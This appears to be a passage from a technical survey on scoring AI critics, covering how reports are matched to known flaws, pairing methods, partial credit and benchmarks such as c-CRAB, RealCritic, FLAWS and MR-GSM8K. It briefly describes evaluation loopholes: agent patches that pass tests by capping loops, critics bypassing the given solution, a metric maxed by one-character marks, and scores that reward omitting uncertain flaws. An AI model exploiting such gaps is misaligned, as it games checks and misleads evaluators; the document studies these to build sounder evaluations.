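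Patches that pass automatic checks but are still wrong are common in practice. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two patching agents the 63 vulnerabilities from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest in which teams' systems searched for vulnerabilities, most of them planted, and wrote patches. The agents also received an input that triggered each vulnerability. A program built the patched software, replayed the input and ran functional tests, and then two experts reviewed the patches. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, the experts rejected 20 of 53 by a 2025 version of Claude Code and 26 of 57 by a simpler agent. Some of the rejected patches limited how many times a loop could run instead of repairing the fault that made it endless. Others changed what the program did or added new bugs.

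Testing a patch against more inputs helps. In the contest's final, the organizers ran each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, not just those from the team that wrote it. Even so, 16% and 21% of the patches from the two highest-scoring teams were wrong.

One patch can also remove several flaws. In one of the contest's programs, a long function contained five memory errors that followed the same pattern. Some systems recognized the pattern and repaired all five together, including errors they had no input to trigger. If a critic reports one of the five and proposes such a patch, a matcher that relies on tests will record five hits. That seems fair if the critic recognized the pattern and generous if it didn't, but the test results are the same in both cases.

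Tests don't reveal a wrong explanation either. If report D had added "because a loop is faster than multiplication," its fix would still pass. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of vulnerability detection, notes that the contest did not explicitly evaluate explanations, but argues that a correct patch requires more understanding than a yes-or-no verdict. This is plausible for a difficult patch, but less so for a one-line fix like D's, which a critic might write out of habit. An evaluator who cares about a report's reasoning also has to compare the cause it gives with the reference cause.

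### Turning review comments into tests

Reviewers often describe a problem without writing the code to fix it. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues therefore had a coding agent carry out the reviewers' advice in their benchmark, c-CRAB. They started with 1,313 comments by human reviewers. GPT-5.2 removed the comments that no test could check and tried to write a test for each of the rest. Each test had to fail on the code under review and pass on the later, corrected version. Claude Code then tried to revise the code with only the human comment as guidance, and the researchers kept the 234 comments for which the revised code passed the test. So if the agent later fails a test when guided by another critic's review, its own lack of skill is less likely to be the reason.

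To score a review tool, they gave its comments to the same coding agent and ran the tests on the revised code.

| Review tool | Comments | Behavioral tests passed (of 42) | Structural tests passed (of 192) | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

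Behavioral tests run the code, while structural tests inspect its text or interface. Claude Code, PR-Agent and Codex tie on the behavioral tests, so the differences between their overall scores come entirely from the structural ones.

A structural test may accept only one of several fixes. In one pull request, a programmer limited some text entries to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a `TextField`, which has no such limit. Claude Code also objected to the limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. The revised code failed because the test checks for the word `TextField`. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues consider this a strength of their method, since a higher limit doesn't solve the underlying problem. The test is reasonable for measuring whether a review leads to the right repair, but as a measure of whether the critic found the flaw, it wrongly records a miss here.

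### When the model needs no help

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a critique by whether the corrected solution written with it reaches the known answer. The critic receives a question and another model's solution, then writes both the critique and the correction. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. About half are already correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. The best of six models, o1-mini, averaged 65.6%, and GPT-4o averaged 55.1%.

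But a model can ignore the given solution and answer the question itself. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut, and they adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage it. When Qwen2.5-72B-Math answered the questions without seeing a solution, it averaged 67.6%, which is higher than any model's score as a critic, including its own 58.7%. A good score on such a test may therefore reflect skill at mathematics more than skill at finding flaws.

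c-CRAB has a similar weakness. The coding agent might notice and repair a flaw that the review never mentioned, and Zhang, Ruan and colleagues don't report how many tests it passes without a review.

The remedy is a control in which the same model revises the same work without a critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran one on writing tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote first drafts, which averaged 72.33 points from an automatic evaluator, and then revised them with different kinds of feedback:

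| Feedback | Average gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| A critique of this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the full gain came without any critique. A critique of a different draft is a useful second control because it looks like real feedback but concerns the wrong text. It helped less than no critique, so the gain from the right critique must come from its points about the draft.

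Subtracting the control's repair rate gives the average effect of a critique, but it doesn't show which flaws the critic found. Suppose a model repairs 30 of 100 flaws alone and 50 with a critique. The critique added a net 20 repairs, but the critic may also have correctly reported many of the 30 flaws the model could repair anyway. An evaluator could use only flaws that the model repeatedly fails to repair alone, though this would leave out flaws that are easier to repair.

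The score also depends heavily on which model makes the correction. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, used separate models to write, criticize and revise. Even their smallest critic, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved meeting schedules by about 10 percentage points over revision without a critique. But when the task was to speed up programs, changing the critic's size moved the final score by at most 4 points, while changing the reviser's size moved it by 50. In one schedule with two errors, the smallest critic found one and the largest found both, a difference that may barely change a score based on corrections.

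### Running a demonstration before and after the fix

The fourth method uses the recorded fix instead of the critic's. The critic supplies a *demonstration*, such as an input that crashes the program or an exploit that breaks into it. The evaluator counts a match if the demonstration works on the flawed version but fails after the recorded fix. The table shows this method applied to claims about the Python example, including the true but unrecorded flaw from the previous section.

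| Claim | Demonstration | Before the fix | After the fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the rows are the same list | Add an entry to one row and look at another | The other row changes | The other row stays empty | Match |
| A negative `n` raises an error | `make_rows(-1)` | No error | No error | Claim not shown |
| An `n` of 2.5 raises an error | `make_rows(2.5)` | Error | Error | A different flaw |

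This method accepts both A and C if they come with the first demonstration, although they mark different lines. It also works for omissions.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 25 software systems with 40 known vulnerabilities, for which companies had paid rewards. The evaluators checked whether an agent's exploit stopped working once a vulnerability was patched. In one system, users could delete projects that belonged to other organizations. An agent's exploit did this on the original version but failed once a patch made the program check the user's organization. Each vulnerability had its own patch, so the evaluators could tell which one the agent had found. The best of eight agents found 12.5% of the vulnerabilities in up to three attempts. An agent could also succeed by causing a general check to fail, for example by making the server unavailable, but this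 doesn't show which vulnerability it found.

The same principle can show how many different flaws a large set of reports contains. Fuzzers, programs that generate inputs in search of crashes, often trigger the same bug thousands of times. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) ran 57,142 crashing inputs on 812 successive versions of one program and recorded when each input stopped causing a crash. All but about a hundred of the inputs traced back to nine bug fixes. A common shortcut, which treats crashes as different bugs if the last few function calls before them differ, would have counted 595 bugs.

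The method works only if the recorded fix removes the reference flaw and nothing else. The fuzzing researchers had to split one code change into five because it repaired several bugs at once. If the fix in the Python example also rounded `n` down to a whole number, the demonstration with 2.5 would stop working too, and the evaluator would wrongly count it as a match.

If the fix is incomplete, the method can reject a correct report. *CyberGym* (2025) describes a flaw in the mapping library GDAL that developers repaired in three steps. When the researchers used only the first step as the fix, AI agents could still trigger the same flaw. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of JavaScript vulnerabilities, found 94 security advisories whose demonstrations still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of those advisories may just name the wrong version.

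A demonstration can also stop working for the wrong reason. *PoCo* (2025) describes an attack that needs steps A and B. If the critic's exploit performs only A and the patch blocks A, the exploit fails after the patch even though it never reached the flaw. An exploit also fails if the patched program no longer starts, so *P2Patch* (2026) has a third outcome, "inconclusive", for build failures and timeouts. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) also requires the demonstration to work again when the patch is removed.

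### Works that nobody can run

All of these tests except text comparison need something to run or an answer to check, such as a program, a mathematics problem with a known answer or a schedule with fixed constraints. Even in software, many flaws can't be tested this way, because fixing unclear documentation or awkward design rarely changes what a program does. Of the 1,313 comments that c-CRAB started with, only 42 ended up with a test that runs the code, partly because many comments were questions or praise.

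An essay has no test suite, so Kim and colleagues use an LLM judge. The judge reads the draft, the critique and the revision together and assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that aspect of the essay improved. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, repeated the scoring, it chose the same critique as the best of four for 89.5% of the prompts. But a critique can do well on all three points even if the weakness it identified isn't on the evaluator's list.

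Fixes to research plans are even harder to test. If a critic says that a planned drug trial needs a control group, a judge can confirm that the researchers added one, but they would have to run the trial to find out how much its absence would have distorted the results. When a plan hasn't been carried out, the evaluator still has to compare the critic's description of the flaw with the recorded one.

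## How are several reports paired with several known flaws?

A rule for comparing one report with one reference flaw doesn't settle how many flaws a critique has found. Reports A and C from the first section both describe the shared list in the Python example. If the same critic wrote both, the bug still counts as only one hit, but it is unclear whether to score the second report as right, wrong or neither. One report can also cover two reference flaws, or fit several about equally well.

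These choices affect precision most. Suppose ten of a critique's eleven reports describe the same real flaw in different words, and the other is a false alarm.

- If each flaw can match only one report, nine of the ten repeats are false, and precision is 1/11, or 9%.
- If the evaluator counts the flaws found and the reports that hit nothing, as in the formula in the first section, precision is 1/2, or 50%.
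- If every repeat is correct, precision is 10/11, or 91%.

*A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (Chen, Gantt and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four constraints an evaluator can impose. Under *one-to-one* matching, which the three rules for marked translation errors also use, each report or flaw has at most one partner. *Many-to-one* matching lets several reports share a flaw, *one-to-many* matching lets one report match several flaws, and the fourth option sets no limits in either direction.

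### Greedy and optimal pairing

One-to-one matching still leaves open which report goes with which flaw. Suppose a paper on a drug trial has three reference flaws, and a critic makes three reports:

- **X**: "Without a control group, the paper cannot conclude that the drug caused the recovery."
- **Y**: "Every patient took the drug, so there is nobody to compare them with."
- **Z**: "The text gives 50 patients and the table gives 40."

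A program scores the similarity of each pair and allows a match at 0.6 or above.

| Report | No control group | Unsupported claim of cause | Inconsistent patient numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A *greedy* matcher repeatedly takes the highest-scoring pair that is still available. It pairs X with the missing control group and Z with the patient numbers. Y is then unmatched, because the only flaw Y fits is already paired with X. This gives two matches, with precision and recall of 67%. An *optimal* matcher considers all the pairs together. It pairs X with the unsupported claim, Y with the missing control group and Z with the patient numbers. This gives three matches, with precision and recall of 100%.

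Greedy pairing always finds at least half as many matches as the best possible pairing, since each pair it takes can block at most two others. Chen and colleagues define the best pairing as the one with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Popov and colleagues instead maximize the number of matched pairs, while Perrella and colleagues choose the pairing with the highest F1. These goals can conflict. If one report scores 1.0 with one flaw and 0.4 with another, and a second report scores 0.4 with the first flaw only, matching just the first report to the first flaw gives a higher total (1.0) than matching both reports (0.8).

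Evaluators still use greedy rules. *Think Before You Code* (2026), a benchmark for how language models deliberate about software, greedily pairs human phrases with model phrases and counts a pair as a match if its similarity exceeds 0.82. Song goes through the reports in the order the critic listed them and credits each planted error once. If each report takes the best flaw still unmatched, the score can depend on the order of the reports. In the drug trial, a critic would get three matches if it listed Y before X, but only two if it listed X first.

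Optimal pairing removes this problem but can still produce odd scores. If the critic had written only X and Z, one-to-one matching would give it two hits out of three, although X clearly covers two of the known flaws. Adding Y, which adds nothing new, raises recall to 100%. If the rule for a single pair is loose, an optimal matcher will also choose the arrangement that benefits most from accidental matches.

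### When greedy and optimal pairing must agree

When flaws are marked as spans of text, a strict enough overlap rule makes the choice of pairing method irrelevant. The *intersection over union* (IoU) of two spans is the number of characters they share divided by the total number of characters they cover together. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018), a paper on dividing images into regions, proves that if regions in the same set never overlap, each region can have an IoU above 0.5 with at most one region in the other set. *The most general manner to injectively align true and predicted segments* (2022) notes that the same proof applies to segments of any set of elements, including words or characters.

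Because reports don't overlap, at most one can have an IoU above one half with a given reference span. Suppose the span has *n* characters. Its union with any report has at least *n* characters, so a report with an IoU above one half must share more than *n*/2 characters with it. Two such reports would together share more than *n* characters with the span, which is impossible. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that no report can match two reference flaws. The IoU must be strictly above one half, because two reports that each mark exactly half of a reference span both have an IoU of 0.5.

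The result is limited because critics often mark the same sentence for two different problems, which makes the spans overlap. The threshold is also strict. The report "took 50 g of aspirin" from the earlier example has an IoU of only 0.2 with the wrong dose, "50 g".

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors in LLM answers about four countries, suggests that a much lower threshold comes closer to what people mean by the same error. It used a language model to judge whether pairs of marked errors described the same problem, and an IoU threshold of 0.2, measured in words, agreed best with those judgments. But a threshold this low no longer guarantees that each span has at most one partner. By the same reasoning as above, a span must have fewer than 1/*t* partners at a threshold of *t*, so at 0.2 it can have up to four. *JuICE* accepts a report if it passes the threshold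 with any reference span, so several reports can get credit for one error.

### Splits, merges and duplicates

A critic *splits* a flaw when it marks it in two pieces, and *merges* two flaws when it covers both with one mark. The rule for propaganda techniques in memes, described earlier, adds up the credit from every piece. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, a benchmark of logical fallacies, show that such a sum can push recall above 100%. In their example, the reference is one 40-character span, and a model marks both the whole span and a 10-character part of it, so recall is 40/40 + 10/40, or 125%. They therefore count only the best-matching piece.

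Other rules give splits reduced credit. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test programs that detect false or unsupported LLM statements, adapts two rules from the detection of text in images. In its version of DetEval, an ordinary match requires the report to cover at least 80% of the reference span and to have at least 40% of its own length inside that span. The pieces of a split must together cover at least 80% of the reference span, and each must pass the 40% test. Every report and reference span in an accepted split or merge earns 0.8 instead of 1. The paper's version of CLEval counts the characters covered and subtracts one for each extra piece.

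The table applies these rules to a 50-character flaw that a critic has marked in two adjoining pieces, of 30 and 20 characters.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every piece earns credit | 100% | 100% |
| Only the best piece counts toward recall (*MAFALDA*) | 100% | 60% |
| One-to-one with partial credit (MPP) | 50% | 60% |
| Reduced credit (DetEval) | 80% | 80% |
| One character off per extra piece (CLEval) | 100% | 98% |

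The CLEval deduction is tiny here but would remove 25% of the recall on a four-character error like "50 g". *Redefining Instance Matching* (2026), a paper on images, handles splits more simply. It counts several predicted regions that correspond to one reference region as one true positive and measures the fit of their union. Splitting a region therefore can't raise the count of regions found.

Whether a critic deserves a penalty for splitting or merging flaws depends partly on how the evaluator wrote the list of known flaws. Suppose a function has five similar memory errors, and a critic writes "none of these five copies checks the length". If the list records the errors separately, this report gets one hit out of five under one-to-one matching and five out of five under one-to-many. If the list records them as one flaw, the report gets full recall under either rule.

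### Crediting a mark inside the reference span

Belikova and Rykov also propose a measure of their own, *Span Coverage F1*, for cases where the reference span is wider than the error itself. It replaces pairing with two questions about containment:

precision = reports that lie entirely inside a reference span / all reports

recall = reference spans that contain at least one entire report / all reference spans

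A report may be narrower than the reference span at no cost, but it fails if it extends even one character beyond it.

Belikova and Rykov tested the measure on 154 LLM answers in which several people had marked the false or unsupported parts. In 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed, one person's marks lay inside the other's. They then scored each person's marks against two references built from the other people's marks. The narrow reference kept only the characters that a majority of the others had marked, and the wide one kept every character that any of them had marked.

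| Measure | Narrow reference | Wide reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| DetEval | 0.574 | 0.239 |
| CLEval | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The same marks score higher against the wide reference under Span Coverage F1 and lower under every other measure. But this new measure is easy to exploit. When Belikova and Rykov reduced each mark to a single character inside the reference span, the marks covered 3.1% of the reference text and still scored a perfect 1.000. They recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure of overlap. It also doesn't penalize duplicates, and a report that merges two neighboring flaws gets no credit, because it doesn't fit inside either one.

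### Matching whole lists with a language model

A language model that pairs reports by meaning can judge each pair separately, which takes 300 comparisons for 20 reports and 15 flaws. It can also work from both lists at once, as GPT-5.4 did for Popov and colleagues. With both lists, the model can take into account that reports X and Y both fit the missing control group and that X also fits another flaw. A program should still check that the model hasn't used an entry twice when the rule forbids it.

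Evaluators can also use the model only for the difficult cases. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models that review code, first has a program check the file, the lines (with a tolerance of five) and the type of comment. This settles about 70% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 decides the rest, where the file is right but the line or type is not. A report in the wrong file therefore never reaches the model, even if it explains the flaw correctly.

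*JuICE* used a similar sequence to build its list of errors. Two native speakers and two language models had each marked the same answers, so the same error could appear up to four times. A program selected pairs of annotations with overlapping spans, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructed to compare root causes, decided whether each pair described the same error. Under its instructions, annotations with different spans and wording could count as the same error, but annotations with identical spans were different errors if their explanations described different problems. The researchers checked 50 of the candidate pairs by hand and found the grouping valid in all of them.

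This rule would keep reports A and B on line 2 of the Python example separate, as it should. It would also keep A and C separate, but only because they mark different lines, so the program would never show the pair to the model. Grouping by pairs can also merge too much. In the drug trial, X matches both the missing control group and the unsupported claim, so an evaluator who merges everything connected by a match would turn two flaws into one.

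### Any of *k* guesses

If each work has only one reference flaw, the evaluator can let the critic make several guesses and count a hit if any is right. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this with 713 altered copies of machine learning papers, each with one error that an LLM planted. The critic returns up to ten excerpts, with the most serious suspected error first, and the score at *k* is the share of copies in which at least one of the first *k* excerpts matches the planted error. Xi and colleagues use *k* to represent the effort of a human reviewer who checks the excerpts in order.

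Wrong guesses aren't penalized, which favors long lists. A critic whose guesses each had an independent 5% chance of being right would score 5% with one guess and 40% with ten. Xi and colleagues limit the number and length of the excerpts so that a critic can't return the whole paper, but critics still differ in how many of the ten guesses they use. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's averages.

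| Critic | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | Excerpts per paper | Planted errors found per 100 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 | 5.2 |

DeepSeek is behind Grok on the first guess, ties it at three and leads by 12 points at ten, mostly because it keeps guessing after Grok has stopped. Gemini is last at *k* = 10 but finds the most planted errors per excerpt a reviewer has to read. That rate favors short lists, because critics put their best guesses first, whereas the score at *k* = 10 favors long ones. A comparison at *k* = 3 is fairer to critics with short and long lists, because most lists have at least three guesses. GPT-5 leads at both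 cutoffs, but its lead over Gemini is 3.5 points at *k* = 3, compared with 19 at *k* = 10.

### Reports that match nothing

Some reports remain unpaired. They aren't necessarily false, because lists of known flaws are rarely complete. An evaluator can count them as false, leave them out by reporting only recall, or have someone check them.

Suppose a paper has five real flaws, but the reference list records only four. The first critic makes five reports. Three match recorded flaws, one describes the missing flaw and one is false. The second critic makes three reports, all of which match recorded flaws.

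| Treatment of unmatched reports | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | Precision 60%, recall 75%, F1 67% | Precision 100%, recall 75%, F1 86% |
| Report only recall | Recall 75% | Recall 75% |
| Check them and add real flaws to the list | Precision 80%, recall 80%, F1 80% | Precision 100%, recall 60%, F1 75% |

One flaw missing from the reference list can reverse the ranking. Counting unmatched reports as false takes little effort, but it penalizes the first critic for finding more flaws. Reporting only recall avoids this penalty but also ignores the first critic's false alarm. Checking the unmatched reports is the most accurate option, but it takes expert time, and adding the confirmed flaws to the list favors the critics whose reports the evaluator checked. If a third critic found a sixth flaw after the checking ended, its report would count as a false positive.

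*JuICE* shows how large the effect can be. Its list includes errors that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 found and two native speakers confirmed. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an F1 of 0.51 against the whole list, the best of the ten main models tested, but only 0.25 against the errors that people found themselves. Its recall falls much less, from 0.55 to 0.46, so most of the drop must come from precision. Calculated from these figures, precision is about 17%, down from 46%. Many of the new "false positives" are errors that two people had confirmed. The open model Gemma 4 31B moves from fifth on the whole list to first on the shorter one, though only by 0.01.

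The full list may favor critics that resemble the two models that helped write it, so neither score is clearly the right one. The native speakers also confirmed the models' reports more often than each other's. Depending on the country and language, they agreed with 84% to 93% of the errors the models marked and 64% to 87% of those another person marked. The models' reports may have been easier to confirm because they were mostly about plain mistakes of language and fact, while people more often objected to tone or cultural associations.

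Experts sometimes disagree about whether a passage contains a flaw. Helwe and colleagues treat such flaws as optional. If the annotators accept both "fallacy" and "no fallacy" for a passage, reporting the fallacy counts as correct when calculating a critic's precision, and omitting it doesn't lower the critic's recall.

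## How much credit should a half-right report get?

Reports B, C and D on the Python bug each agree with the record on something. B marks the right line, C gives the right cause, and D repairs the right line without explaining it. An evaluator who doesn't want to accept or reject such reports outright can give them *partial credit*, a score between zero and one. The main schemes are:

- *All or nothing*: a report earns 1 if it agrees with the record on every required field, and 0 otherwise.
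- *Fixed half point*: a report that agrees only in part earns ½, whichever part that is.
- *Overlap*: the credit depends on how much of the marked text the report and the record share.
- *Added weights*: every field has a weight, and the report earns the weights of the fields it gets right.
- *Gated scoring*: the fields have an order, and a field counts only if the report got the earlier ones right.
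- *Graded scale*: a rater reads the report and gives it a grade.

The table applies these schemes to the five reports. The all-or-nothing and half-point scores are based on the line and the cause. The added weights are 0.3 for the line, 0.5 for the cause and 0.2 for the fix, and the gated column uses the same weights in that order. The grades are 0 for a false report, 1 for a vague one, 2 for a useful but incomplete one and 3 for a full explanation at the right place, each divided by 3. The weights and grades are illustrative.

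| Report | All or nothing | Half point | Overlap | Added weights | Gated | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right line, right cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B: right line, false cause | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C: another line, right cause | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| D: right line and fix, no cause | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| E: vague, no line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
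| **Recall** | **20%** | **50%** | **60%** | **42%** | **28%** | **53%** |

The overlap column has no fractions because the reports and the record all mark whole lines. The half-point scheme gives B, C and D the same score, although B would send a programmer after a bug that doesn't exist. Report C drops from 0.5 to 0 when a report must name the right line to get any credit. Report A loses 0.2 for not proposing a fix, which is fair only if the evaluator asked for one. The graded scale is the only scheme that gives B nothing while crediting both C and D, but it relies on raters agreeing about what makes a report useful.

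Partial credit matters little if few reports are half right. In a sample MUC-5 score report printed by Chinchor and Sundheim, the program got 6,793 of 12,125 entries right and 149 partly right, so half points raised its recall only from 56.0% to 56.6%. If partial matches stayed that rare, MUC-7's decision to give no partial credit changed scores little. Half-right reports are more common in critiques. In Sun and Meng's tests, a critic gave the wrong explanation for between 26% and 55% of the vulnerable functions it flagged, so the credit given to half-right reports can determine much of the score.

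### Gated scoring in MR-GSM8K

In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a gated score for critics of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote step-by-step solutions to word problems, and annotators found 1,428 correct and 1,571 wrong. The critic has to judge whether each solution is correct and, if not, identify the first wrong step and explain the error. The matcher checks the explanation only if the critic rejected a wrong solution and correctly identified the first wrong step.

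The total score combines three measures:

MR-Score = *w*₁ × max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ × ACC_step + *w*₃ × ACC_reason

ACC_step is the share of wrong solutions for which the critic names the right step, and ACC_reason is the share for which it names the right step and also gives the right reason. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures the verdicts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

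Here the four counts refer to whole solutions, and a true positive is a correct solution that the critic accepts. MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. A critic that accepts every solution therefore scores 0, though its accuracy would be nearly 50%. One of the tested models, WizardMath, did accept almost every solution, including 99.3% of the correct ones, and rejected only 0.5% of the wrong ones.

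The published scores are consistent with weights of 0.2 for the verdicts, 0.3 for the step and 0.5 for the reason. Leaving out the verdict, the right step with the right reason earns 0.8, and the right step with a wrong reason earns 0.3, or 37.5% as much.

In one of the paper's examples, a report names the right step but explains the error wrongly. A host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter of them won't come, and a bag costs $2. The answer is 16 × 0.75 × 2 = $24. Step 4 of the solution wrongly adds ¼ to the number of bags. Claude 3 Sonnet named step 4, but its explanation was that the solver should have subtracted ¼ from the number of guests before multiplying. A student who followed this advice would get 15.75 × 0.75 × 2, or about $23.63.

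The gate suits this kind of work because an explanation of a different step usually concerns a different error. It suits code less well. For example, Report C explains the shared list correctly but cites a line four lines away, so a gated score gives it zero, the same as Report E.

### Are the weights right?

Zeng, Chen and colleagues say they considered how hard each task is and how far GPT-4's judgments of the reasons differ from human ones. They also say they chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, and they later described searching over weights in steps of 0.1.

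Separating the models is useful in a benchmark, but it doesn't show that a right reason is worth more to a reader than a right step. It also can't be the only consideration. If it were, an evaluator would put all the weight on the verdicts, because a weighted average never has a wider range than the widest of its parts. Across the models in the paper, without examples in the prompt, MCC, which scores the verdicts, runs from 0 to 63.3 (on a scale of 100), while MR-Score runs only from 0 to 50.5.

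The weights also affect the ranking. These are four of the critics in the same setting:

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | MCC × 100 | Right step | Right step and reason | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5% | 91.8% | 63.3 | 48.8% | 46.3% | 50.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 67.6% | 83.0% | 51.3 | 38.9% | 32.7% | 38.3 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 11.3% | 98.5% | 20.4 | 32.9% | 18.0% | 22.9 |
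| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.7% | 57.1% | 42.0 | 19.1% | 13.5% | 20.9 |

Phi3 rejects 89% of the correct solutions but still scores higher than Qwen. The step and reason measures cover only the wrong solutions, so rejecting a correct solution lowers only the MCC, which has the smallest weight. With equal weights, Qwen would score 24.9 and Phi3 23.8.

An earlier comparison provides a good argument for giving the reason a large weight. Claude 2 found the right step in 331 of 1,573 wrong solutions, and a version of Llama 2 trained for the task found it in 327. People who read the explanations accepted 185 of Claude 2's but only 99 of Llama 2's. A score based on steps alone would rate the two models almost equally.

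Later benchmarks have nevertheless mostly scored whether a report identifies the wrong step, without scoring its explanation of the error. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) introduces MR-MATH, a similar test with harder problems, and scores only the verdict and the step. *MPBench* (2025), which includes images in its problems, asks for either the first wrong step or all wrong steps, and averages the F1 score for wrong steps with the F1 score for correct steps.

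MR-Ben extends MR-GSM8K to subjects such as physics and medicine, and also requires a correction. But *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses only MR-Ben's step labels, because it tests models that rate steps and don't write explanations. A program can easily compare step numbers, while a person or a model has to read a reason. But when only the step numbers are compared, a report with the right step and the wrong reason again gets full credit.

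### Half credit for the wrong severity

A report can also be half right if it finds a flaw but gets the severity wrong. In the 2025 WMT contest, critics labeled each translation error as major or minor. A critic that marked the right characters but gave the wrong severity got half credit for them.

Giving half credit for a wrong severity can change which critic ranks first. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* reports scores with and without this rule. On English–German, the translation critic XCOMET has an F1 of 30.5% and the general model Qwen2.5-Omni has 30.1% when severity is ignored. With half credit for wrong severities, XCOMET falls to 20.5% and Qwen to 27.8%. The test used only 37 segments of speech, so it is weak evidence about which critic is better, but it shows how much the rule can affect scores.

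Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, object to the treatment of false alarms in the version of this score that WMT's earlier contests used. For one translation, the score is

F1 = 2 × credit / (characters the critic marked + characters marked in the reference)

Severity affects only the credit, and a false alarm earns none, so a critic that wrongly marks a comma as a minor error loses as much as one that wrongly marks it as a major error. The score is computed separately for each translation, so it shares a weakness with macro-averaging in that any false alarm in a clean translation reduces it to 0.

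To show the effect, Lyu and colleagues added up to six false errors, one at a time, to human annotations. When the original annotation was empty, only 17.3% of the additions lowered the F1, because the first one had already reduced it to 0. When the original annotation already listed errors, every addition lowered the F1.

Micro-averaging, which the 2025 contest used for its main score, solves the problem that error-free translations cause, but a false major error still lowers the score no more than a false minor error of the same length.

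Lyu and colleagues propose a different score, SoftF1. It gives each character a severity of 1 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one and 0 for none. Let *D* be the sum of the differences between the critic's severities and the reference's, *L* the length of the translation, and *V* and *W* the total severity in the critic's marks and in the reference. Then

soft precision = 1 − *D* / (*L* + *V*)

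soft recall = 1 − *D* / (*L* + *W*)

and SoftF1 is their harmonic mean. In a clean translation of 100 characters, a ten-character false alarm scores about 95% if the critic calls it minor and 90% if it calls it major.

SoftF1 fell after every added error in the test, but it can be high even when a critic reports nothing. If the same translation contains a major error of ten characters and the critic misses it, reporting no errors, SoftF1 is also about 90%. A critic that instead marks ten characters elsewhere as a major error gets 82%. SoftF1 works for its original purpose, comparing annotations of the same sentence, but a high score doesn't show that the critic found any errors.

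Popov and colleagues instead score severe errors separately. Alongside the ordinary F1, they report the share of severe reference errors that the critic found, whatever severity it gave them, and the share of errors it called severe that match a major reference error. A critic that raises many severe false alarms scores badly on the second measure, and neither measure requires deciding how many minor errors equal a major one.

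WMT (2026) still asks critics for both spans and severities. It has also added a task in which critics only have to recognize translations without errors, scored by MCC, which MR-GSM8K also uses for verdicts.

### When silence scores better

If a near miss gets no credit, it can score worse than no answer. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford University, pointed out in 2006 that exact matching penalizes a near miss twice. If a program marks a name but includes one word too many, its answer counts as a false positive and the name it nearly found counts as a false negative. If the program had marked nothing, only the false negative would count.

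Suppose a text has ten reference flaws. A critic can mark five of them exactly and knows roughly where the other five are.

| What the critic reports | Exact matching: precision, recall, F1 | Half point for a near miss: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The five exact ones | 100%, 50%, 67% | 100%, 50%, 67% |
| All ten | 50%, 50%, 50% | 75%, 75%, 75% |

Under exact matching, reporting five real flaws lowers the critic's F1 by 17 points. Training a critic on this score would teach it to leave out flaws whose boundaries are uncertain.

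The size of the incentive follows from the formula for F1. With one-to-one matching,

F1 = 2*C* / (*R* + *K*)

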